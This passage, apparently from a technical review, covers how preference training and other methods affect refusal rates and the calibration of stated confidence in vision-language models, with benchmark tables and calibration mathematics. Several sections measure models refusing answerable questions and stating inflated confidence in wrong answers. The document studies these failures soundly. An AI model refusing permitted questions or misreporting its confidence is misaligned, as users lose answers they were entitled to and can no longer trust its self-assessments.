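| SimPO | 20.0% | 27.7% | 38.9% |

SFT and ORPO, the two methods that directly train the model to reproduce the preferred answer, raised the refusal rate above 80% in every model. DPO raised it by anywhere from 4.5 percentage points in InternVL3-8B to 54 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A short instruction worked much better than DPO for InternVL3-8B. The untrained version refused 65.4% of the questions when Suresh and colleagues told it to refuse if the image lacked enough evidence.

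Another AI model, Qwen3.5, classified the reason given for each refusal. After DPO, the share of refusals that cited missing evidence, a false premise or a similar problem with the question rose from 62% to 88% for InternVL3-2B, from 70% to 82% for InternVL3-8B and from 71% to 97% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Almost all the other refusals gave no clear reason. The stated reasons became more apt, but a model can learn to cite missing evidence without learning to detect when evidence is missing. After SFT, every refusal by InternVL3-2B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B cited one of these problems with the question.

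After DPO, 24.1% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's responses contradicted themselves by both refusing and attempting an answer, up from 2.4%. Even if the table above counts all of these as refusals, at least 64.6% of the model's responses were plain refusals, almost twice its refusal rate before training.

### Whether refusal rises only where it should

Training didn't make the models refuse everything. To check for unnecessary refusals, Suresh and colleagues asked every model to explain what was in each of the 176 images, and none refused. They also tested the models on 650 MMMU questions. Accuracy changed by between −2.15 and +0.92 percentage points, and the margin of error for every change included zero.

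But a request to describe a picture is easy to tell apart from an unanswerable question, so the false-alarm rate on such requests could be zero even if a model refused many specific questions about small or partly hidden objects. The false-alarm rate on POPE also depends on how hard the questions are, since LLaVA-1.5-7B had four times as many false alarms on the adversarial set as on the random one. A harder test would pair each unanswerable question with an answerable version of it. MM-UPD has this design, and *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) uses it to check whether its method preserves right answers while adding refusals. That method changes a model's internal activations instead of training the model, so the results don't show what DPO would do on such pairs.

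Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste built a similar benchmark in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (April 2026). They took answerable questions from two existing benchmarks and removed or altered the evidence in about half of them, for example by masking part of an image or rewriting the question. They then tested three models from 2025 in several set-ups. In the simplest, the prompt allowed the model to refuse. In another, the prompt warned of consequences for wrong answers. In a third, the model first answered without the warning, and a second copy checked the answer and could replace it with a refusal.

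The table covers 553 questions based on MMMU, 253 of them unanswerable. Madhusudhan and colleagues report refusals on the unanswerable questions and on all questions, so the refusal rate for the answerable ones comes from the difference between the two.

| Model and set-up | Refused, unanswerable | Refused, answerable | Peirce score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, simple prompt | 1% | 0% | 0.01 |
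| With warning | 42% | 5% | 0.37 |
| With checker | 83% | 50% | 0.33 |
| GPT-5, simple prompt | 5% | 1% | 0.04 |
| With warning | 37% | 11% | 0.26 |
| With checker | 62% | 22% | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, simple prompt | 4% | 1% | 0.03 |
| With warning | 18% | 2% | 0.16 |
| With checker | 56% | 29% | 0.28 |

With the simple prompt, all three models answered at least 95% of the unanswerable questions. The warning increased refusals mainly on unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about which questions were unanswerable but rarely used it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, adding a checker doubled the correct refusals compared with the warning, but the model also refused half of the answerable questions, and its Peirce score fell slightly. For the other two models, the checker raised the Peirce score despite many more unnecessary refusals.

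Stated confidence contained some of the same information. When Madhusudhan and colleagues asked GPT-5 to rate its confidence from 1 to 5 and counted ratings of 3 or lower as refusals, it refused 39% of the unanswerable questions and about 14% of the answerable ones. A different cut-off would change both rates, so a low refusal rate doesn't by itself show how informative a model's confidence is.

With the warning and step-by-step reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 78.5% of the questions whose wording made them impossible to answer, but only 26.2% of those where part of the image was missing. The benchmark tested only models that had finished training, so it can't show whether preference training caused their reluctance to refuse. A test of refusal before and after DPO would need to measure the two kinds of question separately, because a model could learn to recognize unanswerable wording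 without getting better at noticing what it can't see.

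## Surveys of confidence in released vision-language models

Surveys of released VLMs show how well confidence matches accuracy, but they can't show whether preference training caused any mismatch. Most of the models went through both SFT and preference training, some also went through reinforcement learning, and the surveys don't test the checkpoints between these stages. The surveys also lag behind the newest models, and every model with a confidence figure below came out in 2025 or earlier.

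### Stated confidence across model families

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, asked VLMs to reason step by step, answer a question and state a confidence between 0% and 100%. They divided the models into three groups: instruction-tuned models, which developers typically give SFT and preference training; text reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer; and visual reasoning models, which also use images within that reasoning. The table shows results on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU with ten options per question, and on MathVision, a set of math problems with diagrams.

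| Model | Group | MMMU-Pro accuracy | MMMU-Pro ECE | MathVision accuracy | MathVision ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Visual reasoning | 73.7% | 0.047 | 56.0% | 0.111 |
| o4-mini | Visual reasoning | 68.7% | 0.174 | 52.4% | 0.327 |
| o1 | Text reasoning | 70.4% | 0.245 | 51.0% | 0.447 |
| Kimi-VL-Thinking | Text reasoning | 45.2% | 0.433 | 30.5% | 0.598 |
| GPT-4.1 | Instruction-tuned | 65.0% | 0.321 | 43.0% | 0.535 |
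| InternVL3-78B | Instruction-tuned | 55.1% | 0.387 | 34.2% | 0.617 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Instruction-tuned | 53.8% | 0.392 | 40.8% | 0.580 |
| Kimi-VL-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 38.7% | 0.492 | 28.3% | 0.612 |

The instruction-tuned models have ECEs slightly below their error rates. GPT-4.1 got 35% of the MMMU-Pro questions wrong, with an ECE of 0.321, and 57% of the MathVision questions wrong, with an ECE of 0.535. A model whose stated confidence is near 100% on almost every answer would produce this pattern. InternVL3-78B is known to have been trained with mixed preference optimization (MPO), but its ECE can't be attributed to MPO without the same measurement on the pre-MPO checkpoint.

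o3's accuracy on MMMU-Pro was only three points above o1's, but its ECE was about a fifth as large, so higher accuracy doesn't explain the difference. Xuan and colleagues attribute the improvement to reasoning with images. The evidence for this comes mostly from o3, since o4-mini also reasons with images and still had an ECE of 0.327 on MathVision. OpenAI hasn't published enough about how it trained either model to rule out other causes.

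The two Kimi models allow a closer comparison of instruction tuning with text reasoning, and accuracy explains most of the difference in their calibration error. On MMMU-Pro, the reasoning version was 6.5 percentage points more accurate and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.059 lower. If both versions were overconfident at every confidence level, their average confidence was almost the same.

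Xuan and colleagues also gave models the same problems as images and as text, for example a mathematical function as a graph or as a formula. On the mathematics problems, InternVL3-78B had an ECE of 0.007 with text and 0.339 with images, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B had an ECE of 0.008 with text and 0.353 with images. Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered far fewer questions correctly with images than with text but stated nearly the same confidence. Its accuracy with images was 60.3%, so if it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 96%.

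*Do LVLMs Know What They Know?* (Ding, Ni and Bi, 2025) compared VLMs with the text-only models they were built from and found a different result. On questions available both with and without an image, the VLMs were less accurate but less confident, and their confidence better matched whether their answers were correct. This is compatible with the finding above, which came from comparing two inputs to the same model.

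### GPT-4.1 and o3 on a Vietnamese benchmark

The results from *VMMU*, a benchmark from Vietnam, include a clear example of overconfidence and one of underconfidence, which ECE alone can't tell apart. Dang, Vo and colleagues (2025) collected 2,548 multiple-choice questions from school-leaving exams, driving tests and IQ tests. Each item is a single picture containing the question, the options and a diagram, chart or traffic scene. After a model chose an option, the researchers asked it in a second turn how confident it was.

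Subtracting accuracy from average confidence shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident on average. Combined with ECE, this difference also shows how much of the ECE comes from overconfident bins and how much from underconfident ones.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap | ECE | From overconfident bins | From underconfident bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 51.6% | 96.8% | +45.2 | 0.482 | 0.467 | 0.015 |
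| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.6% | 76.1% | +25.5 | 0.285 | 0.270 | 0.015 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.3% | 93.2% | +21.9 | 0.338 | 0.278 | 0.059 |
| o3 | 74.0% | 56.7% | −17.3 | 0.177 | 0.002 | 0.175 |

GPT-4.1 was overconfident by 45 percentage points, while o3 was underconfident by 17, at nearly every level of confidence. A person who checked only answers with confidence below 70% would probably check many of o3's correct answers and very few of GPT-4.1's wrong ones.

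The accuracies in the table give each of the seven subjects equal weight. If they were weighted by the number of questions, o3's accuracy would be about 76.1% and the gap between its confidence and accuracy would be 19.3 points. That gap is larger than its ECE, which is impossible if all the figures use the same weights, so the confidence and ECE figures are probably subject averages too. Gemini's figures are harder to explain because its average confidence is 93.2%, less than seven points below the maximum. Underconfident bins could therefore contribute 0.059 to its ECE only if almost every answer given with less than full confidence was right. An error in reading or scoring some of its confidence values seems more likely.

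### Why nearly constant confidence has little resolution

GPT-4.1's average confidence also limits how well it can have separated right answers from wrong ones. Even if it stated 100% for every right answer, its average confidence in wrong answers must have been at least

$$\frac{0.968 - 0.516}{1 - 0.516} \approx 0.93$$

Models usually state confidence in round numbers, so when the average is high, most answers fall into one or two groups. Suppose the model had matched the observed average by stating 100% for 84% of its answers and 80% for the other 16%. If 56% of the first group and 30% of the second were right, resolution would be only 0.009, compared with a maximum of 0.250, the uncertainty term. Even if every answer in the second group were wrong and overall accuracy stayed the same, resolution would be about 0.05, a fifth of the maximum.

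Token confidence can separate correct answers from incorrect ones better than written confidence does, even when the two have the same average. Its values aren't rounded, so they keep small differences that can help rank the answers. Those differences are lost when a model writes "95%" or "100%".

### Medical images

In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (April 2026), Byun, Corbeil and colleagues tested eight open VLMs on three sets of questions about medical images, mainly X-rays and other scans. The models had to say, for example, which organ an image showed or whether it contained an abnormality. Their main measure was sampled confidence, for which they had each model answer every question 20 times and grouped answers with the same meaning.

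| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 56.2% | 86.0% | +29.8 | 0.316 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.5% | 94.3% | +33.8 | 0.340 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.1% | 95.4% | +30.4 | 0.307 |
| InternVL3-2B | 55.4% | 77.4% | +22.0 | 0.227 |
| InternVL3-8B | 61.8% | 81.1% | +19.2 | 0.204 |
| InternVL3-38B | 54.9% | 76.7% | +21.8 | 0.231 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 43.4% | 64.0% | +20.6 | 0.213 |
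| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 47.2% | 75.1% | +27.9 | 0.285 |

Every model was overconfident, with average confidence 19 to 34 points above accuracy. This gap is nearly equal to ECE for each model, so underconfident bins contribute less than 0.01 to any model's ECE. Size made little difference to the gap. Accuracy and confidence both rose by nine points from the smallest Qwen3-VL to the largest.

A model with high sampled confidence in a wrong answer keeps making the same mistake. For Qwen3-VL-32B, about 19 of 20 answers agreed on average. By the calculation used for GPT-4.1, Qwen3-VL-32B's wrong answers must have had an average agreement of at least 87%. Asking this model the same question again would therefore rarely expose an error.

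Changing the prompt didn't reliably help either. Step-by-step reasoning helped little or not at all, and most other ways of asking for stated confidence did no better than a simple request. Overconfidence was worse on open questions than on those with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no. Even on fixed-answer questions, though, AUROC for the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters was between 0.52 and 0.66 for both sampled and stated confidence, not far above chance. Byun and colleagues found that recalibration lowered ECE but left AUROC essentially unchanged, as the theory predicts.

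*MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, August 2026), a larger medical benchmark, reports more than 1,638 experiments on image classifiers related to CLIP. These classifiers turn images and label texts into vectors and choose the label whose vector best matches the image. They don't write answers, so the results reveal little about preference training, but they do show how much calibration depends on how developers adapt a model. On retinal photographs, methods that learned a short prompt for the classifier had broadly similar accuracies, from about 66% to 75%, but their average ECE ranged from about 0.035 to 0.23.

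A method's calibration ranking on one dataset was also a poor guide to its ranking on another. Sharifdeen and colleagues ranked seven training and correction methods by ECE on one dataset, then again on images from another source. They compared the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The correlation averaged −0.06 over 30 comparisons and was not significantly positive in any of them.

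### Errors that persist without the image

On the Vietnamese benchmark, Dang, Vo and colleagues gave five models each question and its options as text, first without the picture and then with it. On average, 42% of the errors made with the picture repeated the answer given without it. Some of these matches would happen by chance, since a question with four options has only three wrong answers. The rest are consistent with models settling on an answer from the text and keeping it when they see the image.

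### Confidence when noise destroys the evidence

Confidence in an answer about an image should fall when the model can't see the relevant detail. Du, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (CVPR 2026) by gradually adding noise to the parts of images that contained the evidence for an answer. Accuracy fell sharply, but average confidence stayed almost flat.

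They measured confidence with a score based on token probabilities. At each position, they took the $k$ most likely tokens and averaged the negative logarithms of their probabilities, then averaged over the whole response:

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p_t^{(i)}\right)$$

$T$ is the number of tokens in the response and $p_t^{(i)}$ is the probability of the $i$-th most likely token at position $t$. If one token has nearly all the probability, the others have very small probabilities and large negative logarithms, so the score is high. In the paper's illustrations, 15.2 is a low score and 17.3 a high one.

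On MathVision, noise lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score by 0.32, about a seventh of the difference between those two examples, and covering part of the image lowered it by 0.24. Changing the viewpoint and pixelating the image raised it slightly, by 0.09 and 0.11. With the paper's own training method, the score fell by 0.86 to 1.39 under the same four conditions. The supplement to *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* repeats the test on two VLMs with several kinds of image damage, and the confidence distributions for intact and damaged images largely overlap.

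The MathVision figures are weaker evidence than the experiment with increasing noise. The model answers only about 23% of the questions correctly with intact images, so its accuracy had little room to fall. Its ECE rose only from 0.646 to 0.662 with noise, which suggests that accuracy didn't fall far. The confidence score also averages over every token in the response, including grammar and standard phrases that are predictable whatever the image shows. A drop in confidence at the few tokens that describe the evidence could therefore barely change the average. The test shows that this score is a poor indicator of a damaged image, but the probability of the final answer might respond more strongly.

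### Confidence that barely depends on the reasoning

A model states its confidence after describing the image and reasoning, so that confidence could reflect problems in either step. In September 2026, Yang, Han and colleagues tested this possibility in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*. They compared Qwen3-VL models with VL-Calibration, a version of the same models that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to state calibrated confidence.

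They first replaced one part of a response and kept the rest. When they swapped in a different image description, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL's distribution over confidence values hardly changed in about 40% of cases before calibration training and 82% to 90% after. Replacing the reasoning had more effect. The distribution hardly changed in 18% to 23% of cases before calibration training and 34% to 48% after.

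They then blocked the model's access to its own description, reasoning and answer before it stated its confidence. The table gives averages over ten benchmarks. The last column is confidence with access minus confidence without it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | ECE | AUROC | Effect of access on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.432 | 0.537 | +0.043 |
| VL-Calibration-4B | 0.116 | 0.764 | −0.012 |
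| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.402 | 0.561 | +0.079 |
| VL-Calibration-8B | 0.081 | 0.768 | −0.018 |

Calibration training greatly improved ECE and AUROC, yet the trained models were slightly more confident without access to their own responses. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" appeared in 57% of the trained 4-billion-parameter model's responses, but its confidence didn't systematically fall after them.

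Blocking the whole response creates an input unlike anything in ordinary use, so the small rise in confidence could be an artefact. The replacement test is more convincing because the model still receives a normal response. Confidence did depend partly on content. When Yang, Han and colleagues compared correct responses with versions containing a single error, VL-Calibration-8B was on average 6.5 points more confident in the correct ones. Its confidence changed least when the error was in the description of the image.

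### How a model can have low ECE and fail both tests

A model can achieve low ECE by learning how often it is right on each type of question, without judging the particular image or its own reasoning. Suppose it answers 500 questions about colour, 90% of them correctly, and 500 about counting, 50% of them correctly. If it always states 90% confidence for colour and 50% for counting, its ECE is zero and its resolution is 0.04. Its AUROC is 0.74, close to VL-Calibration's average AUROC.

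Now suppose noise lowers its accuracy to 60% on colour and 30% on counting. The model still recognizes the type of question from the text, so it states the same confidence as before. ECE rises to

$$0.5 \times 0.30 + 0.5 \times 0.20 = 0.25$$

Removing or altering the reasoning doesn't change the model's confidence either, so the model fails both tests despite its perfect ECE on the original images. Its AUROC is also misleading because it comes entirely from the difference between question types. The confidence scores can't help a user find the counting answers that need checking.

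No published model has failed both tests while having a low ECE. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a high ECE in the noise test, and VL-Calibration was evaluated only on the reasoning test. Adding noise to the images given to VL-Calibration would show whether its low ECE depends on the image or mainly on the type of question.

### Token, stated and sampled confidence in the same models

Ding and colleagues measured all three kinds of confidence in three VLMs, using 500 or 550 questions from each of three datasets. They reduced each measure to "confident" or "not confident" and counted how often "confident" went with a right answer or "not confident" with a wrong one. Averaged over the three datasets, the match rates were:

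| Model | Stated | Sampled | Token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 61% | 55% | 67% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 40% | 76% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-16B | 40% | 68% | 65% |

Token confidence beat stated confidence in all nine combinations of model and dataset, and sampled confidence did so in seven. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Ding and colleagues used separate labelled questions to choose the cut-offs for token and sampled confidence but made no such adjustment for stated confidence.

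A model can also get a high match rate by doubting every answer. When told that its answer seemed wrong, LLaVA-1.5 withdrew its confidence every time. Its match rate still averaged 72%, because most of its answers were wrong. Sampled confidence scored only four points higher, and nearly all of that advantage came from one dataset, Visual7W, where sampled confidence scored 71% and doubting every answer scored 58%.

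How a model is asked for its confidence can matter a great deal. On one dataset, 14% of Qwen2.5-VL's responses were confident and wrong when it gave its answer and confidence together, compared with 67% when it was asked for its confidence in a second turn. The Vietnamese benchmark also used a second turn, which may have raised GPT-4.1's stated confidence, though o3 was underconfident under the same procedure.

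Match rates combine calibration with the ability to rank answers, and a confidence measure that does better on one can do worse on the other. Dang and colleagues compared token confidence with stated confidence. Token confidence had the higher AUROC for all seven models on three general benchmarks, MMBench, MMStar and ConBench. On the harder MMMU-Pro, stated confidence had the higher AUROC for at least four of the five open models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B (0.72 compared with 0.57).

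For GPT-4o on MMStar, stated confidence had a lower ECE than token confidence (0.217 compared with 0.284), but token confidence had a higher AUROC (0.74 compared with 0.59). Token confidence would therefore be better for finding wrong answers, and recalibration could reduce its ECE.

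## Methods that restore calibration

Researchers have also used preference training and reinforcement learning to improve calibration. If the same kind of training improves calibration when it rewards something different, then learning from preference pairs doesn't inherently harm calibration. But improving calibration this way doesn't show which mechanism originally caused the overconfidence.

### Pairs that differ only in stated confidence

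Leng and colleagues tested a calibrated version of DPO on text models. It creates two more pairs from each ordinary preference pair. In the first, both responses give the preferred answer, one with a high confidence score and one with a low score, and the high-scoring response is marked as better. In the second, both responses give the rejected answer, again with a high and a low score, and the low-scoring response is marked as better.

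Such a pair acts only on the score. If both responses begin with "dog" and one continues with 9 and the other with 2, the probability of "dog" cancels out of the DPO loss:

$$\frac{\rho(\text{dog, 9})}{\rho(\text{dog, 2})} = \frac{\rho(9 \mid \text{dog})}{\rho(2 \mid \text{dog})}$$

Training can therefore change how confident the model says it is without directly changing its answer.

These pairs mainly improve resolution, because answers that are usually preferred get high scores and the others get low ones. The scores may still need correcting, since DPO with a small $\beta$ can push them to the extremes. Even so, in Leng and colleagues' tests, which included no images, the method usually gave a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than ordinary DPO. DPO can therefore improve the calibration of stated confidence when the pairs are about confidence.

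### Using noise to set the target confidence

*Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called Calibration through Semantic Perturbation (CSP). It hides an object behind random noise and trains the VLM to state less confidence the less visible the object is.

CSP starts with an image, a question and an answer. A small language model picks out the main object in the text, and two vision models find its outline. The method then draws a target confidence $c$ between 0% and 100% and adds noise inside the outline in

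$$T_c = T_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{c}{100}\right)$$

steps. A target of 100% leaves the image untouched, and a target of 80% uses a fifth of the maximum number of steps. The rest of the picture stays clear.

The model first goes through SFT on the target percentages, then preference training with SimPO. For a target percentage $c$, the preferred response is $c$ and the rejected one is $100\% - c$, so 80% is paired with 20%. At a target of 50%, the two responses are identical and the pair provides no training signal. No pair compares 80% with a nearby value such as 70%, so the model has to learn the exact value mostly from SFT.

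Zhao and colleagues tested four models on POPE and AMBER. They counted a question as right if the correct answer got the highest stated confidence, so their accuracy differs from ordinary POPE accuracy. These are the results on POPE's adversarial set:

| Model | Accuracy by confidence, before | After | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 27% | 61% | 0.548 | 0.441 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 4% | 72% | 0.477 | 0.395 |
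| InternVL2-8B | 66% | 78% | 0.185 | 0.129 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 28% | 64% | 0.379 | 0.240 |

ECE fell in all 20 combinations of model and test set. But Qwen2-VL-7B's 4% accuracy on yes-or-no questions is far below chance, probably because it gave both answers the same confidence or replied in an unusable format. Part of its gain may therefore come from learning to use the confidence scale at all.

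The remaining errors are large. On AMBER's questions about attributes, Zhao and colleagues report that Qwen-VL-Chat's Brier score improved from 0.473 to 0.278, which is still worse than the 0.25 it would get by stating 50% every time. Qwen2-VL-7B's ECE on POPE is 0.395, higher than its error rate of 0.28. Overconfidence can't contribute more to ECE than the error rate, so underconfident bins must contribute at least 0.11.

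The training targets could explain this, because they measure how much noise covers an object, not how often the model is right. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions is right about half the time, but CSP trains it to give 0% confidence when the noise is strongest. The confidence scores could therefore rank answers well and still be poor probabilities. AUROC also rose for all four models on the attribute questions, so CSP seems to improve both resolution and the reliability term, but it leaves much for recalibration to correct.

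### What the preference stage added

Zhao and colleagues removed parts of CSP in turn and retested Qwen2-VL-7B on the adversarial set. They plot the results but don't give the numbers in the text. SFT alone brought moderate gains, well short of the full method's, and SimPO alone brought almost none. Running both stages on the original preference data, without noise or confidence targets, brought no improvement.

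The preference stage therefore helped only after SFT had taught the model the confidence scale, and only with pairs about confidence. This supports the view that the effect depends on what the pairs reward. The evidence is incomplete because the full method also involved more training than SFT alone. Comparing it with two rounds of SFT would have been fairer.

SimPO had a side effect on AMBER's attribute questions, where it mostly changed how readily the model said "yes". Accuracy was 78.2% before training, 80.3% after SFT and 80.9% after SimPO, but the published precision and recall imply that SimPO raised both the hit rate, from 0.77 to 0.87, and the false-alarm rate, from 0.17 to 0.25.

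Both benchmarks were separate from the training data, so the gains carried over to some new photographs. Zhao and colleagues did not test calibration on medical or scientific images.

### Why a Brier reward favours honest confidence

A preference pair records which of two confidence scores was better but not by how much. Reinforcement learning can use the size of the error. One such method, RLCR, gives an answer 1 point if it is right and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. For an answer with a true chance $q$ of being right and a stated confidence $c$, the expected reward is

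$$q - \left[(c-q)^2 + q(1-q)\right] = q^2 - (c-q)^2$$

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $c$ equals the probability $q$ that the answer is correct. This maximum is $q^2$, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. An answer with a 70% chance of being correct earns 0.49 on average if the model states 70% confidence, and 0.40 if it states 100%.

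*VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) builds on this reward but gives the squared error twice the weight. When the model's stated confidence equals its chance $q$ of being right, the expected reward from these two parts becomes $2q^2 - q$, which is negative when $q$ is between zero and one half. For example, if the best available answer has a 30% chance of being right, giving it with 30% confidence earns −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. The model apparently did not learn to give wrong answers deliberately, because accuracy rose on every benchmark.

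### Separate confidence in seeing and reasoning

VL-Calibration has the model describe the image, reason about the question, and then state one confidence score for the description and another for the reasoning. The overall confidence is their harmonic mean:

$$\Phi = \frac{2\,c_{\text{vis}}\,c_{\text{reas}}}{c_{\text{vis}} + c_{\text{reas}}}$$

The lower score has more influence than in an ordinary average. Scores of 0.9 for seeing and 0.3 for reasoning give 0.45 instead of 0.60.

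The Brier reward applies to $\Phi$, so it can't determine the two scores separately. A pair of scores of 0.6 and 0.6 gives the same $\Phi$ as 0.9 and 0.45. Visual confidence therefore needs its own target, but the training data don't show whether each description is right. Xiao and colleagues use a substitute based on two measurements:

- They mask 80% of the image and measure how much the probabilities of the description's tokens change. A large change suggests that the description depends on the image.
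- They measure the entropy of those probabilities on the intact image. Low entropy means the model strongly favours particular words.

The target is higher when the change is large and the entropy is low. In a check, Gemini 3 Pro judged 1,500 descriptions as correct or incorrect, and the combined measure separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.746. Xiao and colleagues rescale the target within each training batch, so its average is about 0.5 no matter how many descriptions are correct. The target therefore ranks descriptions without estimating their accuracy.

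When an answer scores below its group's average, training also increases the penalty on description tokens with low visual certainty by up to 10%.

### Results of VL-Calibration

Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models on 12,000 problems and tested them on thirteen benchmarks. The averages were:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untreated | 51.6% | 0.421 | 0.524 |
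| Qwen3-VL-4B, RLCR | 70.4% | 0.167 | 0.694 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, VL-Calibration | 72.7% | 0.098 | 0.763 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untreated | 61.0% | 0.401 | 0.553 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VL-Calibration | 76.1% | 0.071 | 0.764 |

For the smaller model, the average reliability term was at least $0.421^2 = 0.177$ before training and at most 0.098 afterwards, so it improved. The rise in AUROC from near chance to 0.763 indicates that resolution improved too.

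Some of the ECE figures for untreated models look inflated. Qwen3-VL-4B correctly answered 51.4% of the questions on Geo3K, a geometry benchmark, so overconfidence alone could produce an ECE of at most 0.486, but the published figure is 0.773. The model may have been very underconfident in many right answers, or the evaluation may have counted missing confidence scores as zero. The comparison with RLCR is more reliable because both models had learned to state confidence.

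When Xiao and colleagues changed RLCR only by asking for two scores, ECE barely moved (0.167 to 0.164) and AUROC fell slightly. Adding the visual target lowered ECE to 0.121 and raised AUROC to 0.751. The extra penalty on uncertain tokens accounts for the rest of the gain.

The comparison also covered several text methods adapted to VLMs, including the reinforcement learning method of Leng and colleagues and LACIE, which uses DPO with a second model as a listener. RLCR did better than all of these on both accuracy and calibration. The size of the reward therefore seems to help, though the methods also differ in other ways.

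VL-Calibration also worked on InternVL3.5-4B, which had already undergone mixed preference optimization (MPO). ECE was 0.103 and AUROC 0.701, compared with 0.209 and 0.649 for RLCR on the same model. Xiao and colleagues give no figures for the model without calibration training, so it is unclear whether MPO had harmed its calibration. But the model still learned to state fairly well-calibrated confidence after the earlier preference training.

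### VL-Calibration on unfamiliar and missing images

Calibration gains carried over unevenly to unfamiliar problems. On held-out problems from the same collection, Qwen3-VL-4B's ECE was 0.026 after training. On MMMU-Pro it was 0.335, down from 0.474 but about the same as the best competing method's 0.340. The larger model reached 0.220.

ECE had little room to improve where the untreated model was already well calibrated. On A-OKVQA, which asks common-sense questions about everyday photographs, Qwen3-VL-4B's ECE fell from 0.022 to 0.017. AUROC rose from 0.584 to 0.695, so confidence became more useful for finding errors even though average calibration hardly changed.

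To test whether confidence depends on the image, Xiao and colleagues removed the images from DynaMath, a benchmark of generated mathematics problems. Average confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.70 in the untreated Qwen3-VL-4B, from 0.94 to 0.53 after RLCR, and from 0.83 to 0.22 after VL-Calibration.

The trained model clearly responds to a missing image, so its confidence probably doesn't depend only on the type of question. But a missing image is much easier to notice than a missing detail. Xiao and colleagues also don't report the model's accuracy without the images, which its confidence should match. The test also doesn't address the separate finding by Yang, Han and colleagues that the model's stated confidence depends little on its own reasoning.

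### Rewarding a change in confidence

The training method in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* works with token confidence instead. The model answers each question twice, once with the original image and once with noise over the areas most relevant to the question. Its confidence reward is

$$R = \alpha \tanh(\beta\,\Delta C) + (2y - 1)\,C$$

where $\Delta C$ is confidence with the original image minus confidence with the noisy one, $C$ is normalized confidence with the original image, and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the first term, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in DPO. Separate rewards cover accuracy and format.

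The first term favours a drop in confidence under noise. The second adds $C$ for a right answer and subtracts it for a wrong one. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the second term's expected value is $0.4C$, which is highest at maximum confidence. If the chance is 30%, the expected value is $-0.4C$, which is highest at zero confidence. The reward therefore encourages the model to separate likely right answers from likely wrong ones but, unlike the Brier score, not to report the probability that an answer is right.

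The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MathVision fit this analysis:

| Image | ECE, untreated | ECE, trained | AUROC, untreated | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.646 | 0.622 | 0.548 | 0.594 |
| With noise | 0.662 | 0.638 | 0.600 | 0.602 |
| Partly covered | 0.662 | 0.651 | 0.539 | 0.563 |
| Changed viewpoint | 0.650 | 0.642 | 0.552 | 0.573 |
| Pixelated | 0.654 | 0.631 | 0.600 | 0.617 |

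On original images, ECE fell by 0.023 while accuracy rose from 23.0% to 26.4%. The accuracy gain is large enough to explain the whole fall in ECE, so there is little evidence of better calibration. AUROC rose by 0.046, which is some evidence of better resolution. The paper's much higher headline accuracy of 42.4% relies on a system that consults Gemini 2.5 Pro when answering.

The larger drops in the trained model's confidence also occurred with image changes that were not in its training, but they did not make confidence a much better indicator of errors. Confidence dropped the most under noise, yet AUROC rose by only 0.002. Lowering confidence in every answer about a noisy image doesn't help a user tell which of those answers are wrong.

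### Temperature, Platt and isotonic recalibration

Recalibration corrects the reported confidence without changing the model. Three common methods differ in the kind of correction they fit.

Temperature scaling divides the log-probabilities of the options by a number $T$, then normalizes the resulting probabilities to sum to one. A $T$ above 1 lowers confidence. In the earlier two-answer example, DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ multiplied all log-odds by 11, so $T = 11$ would restore the original probabilities exactly.

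With more than two options, temperature scaling can change how answers to different questions rank by confidence, because each answer's scaled confidence depends on the probabilities of all its question's options. Suppose one question has option probabilities of 0.64, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.12, and another has 0.60, 0.40, 0 and 0. With $T = 2$, the top probabilities become 0.43 and 0.55, which reverses their order. AUROC and resolution can therefore rise or fall slightly. Temperature scaling also can't correct a stated confidence of 100%, because its log-odds are infinite and remain so after division by $T$.

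Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two parameters:

$$f(c) = \sigma(a\,c + b)$$

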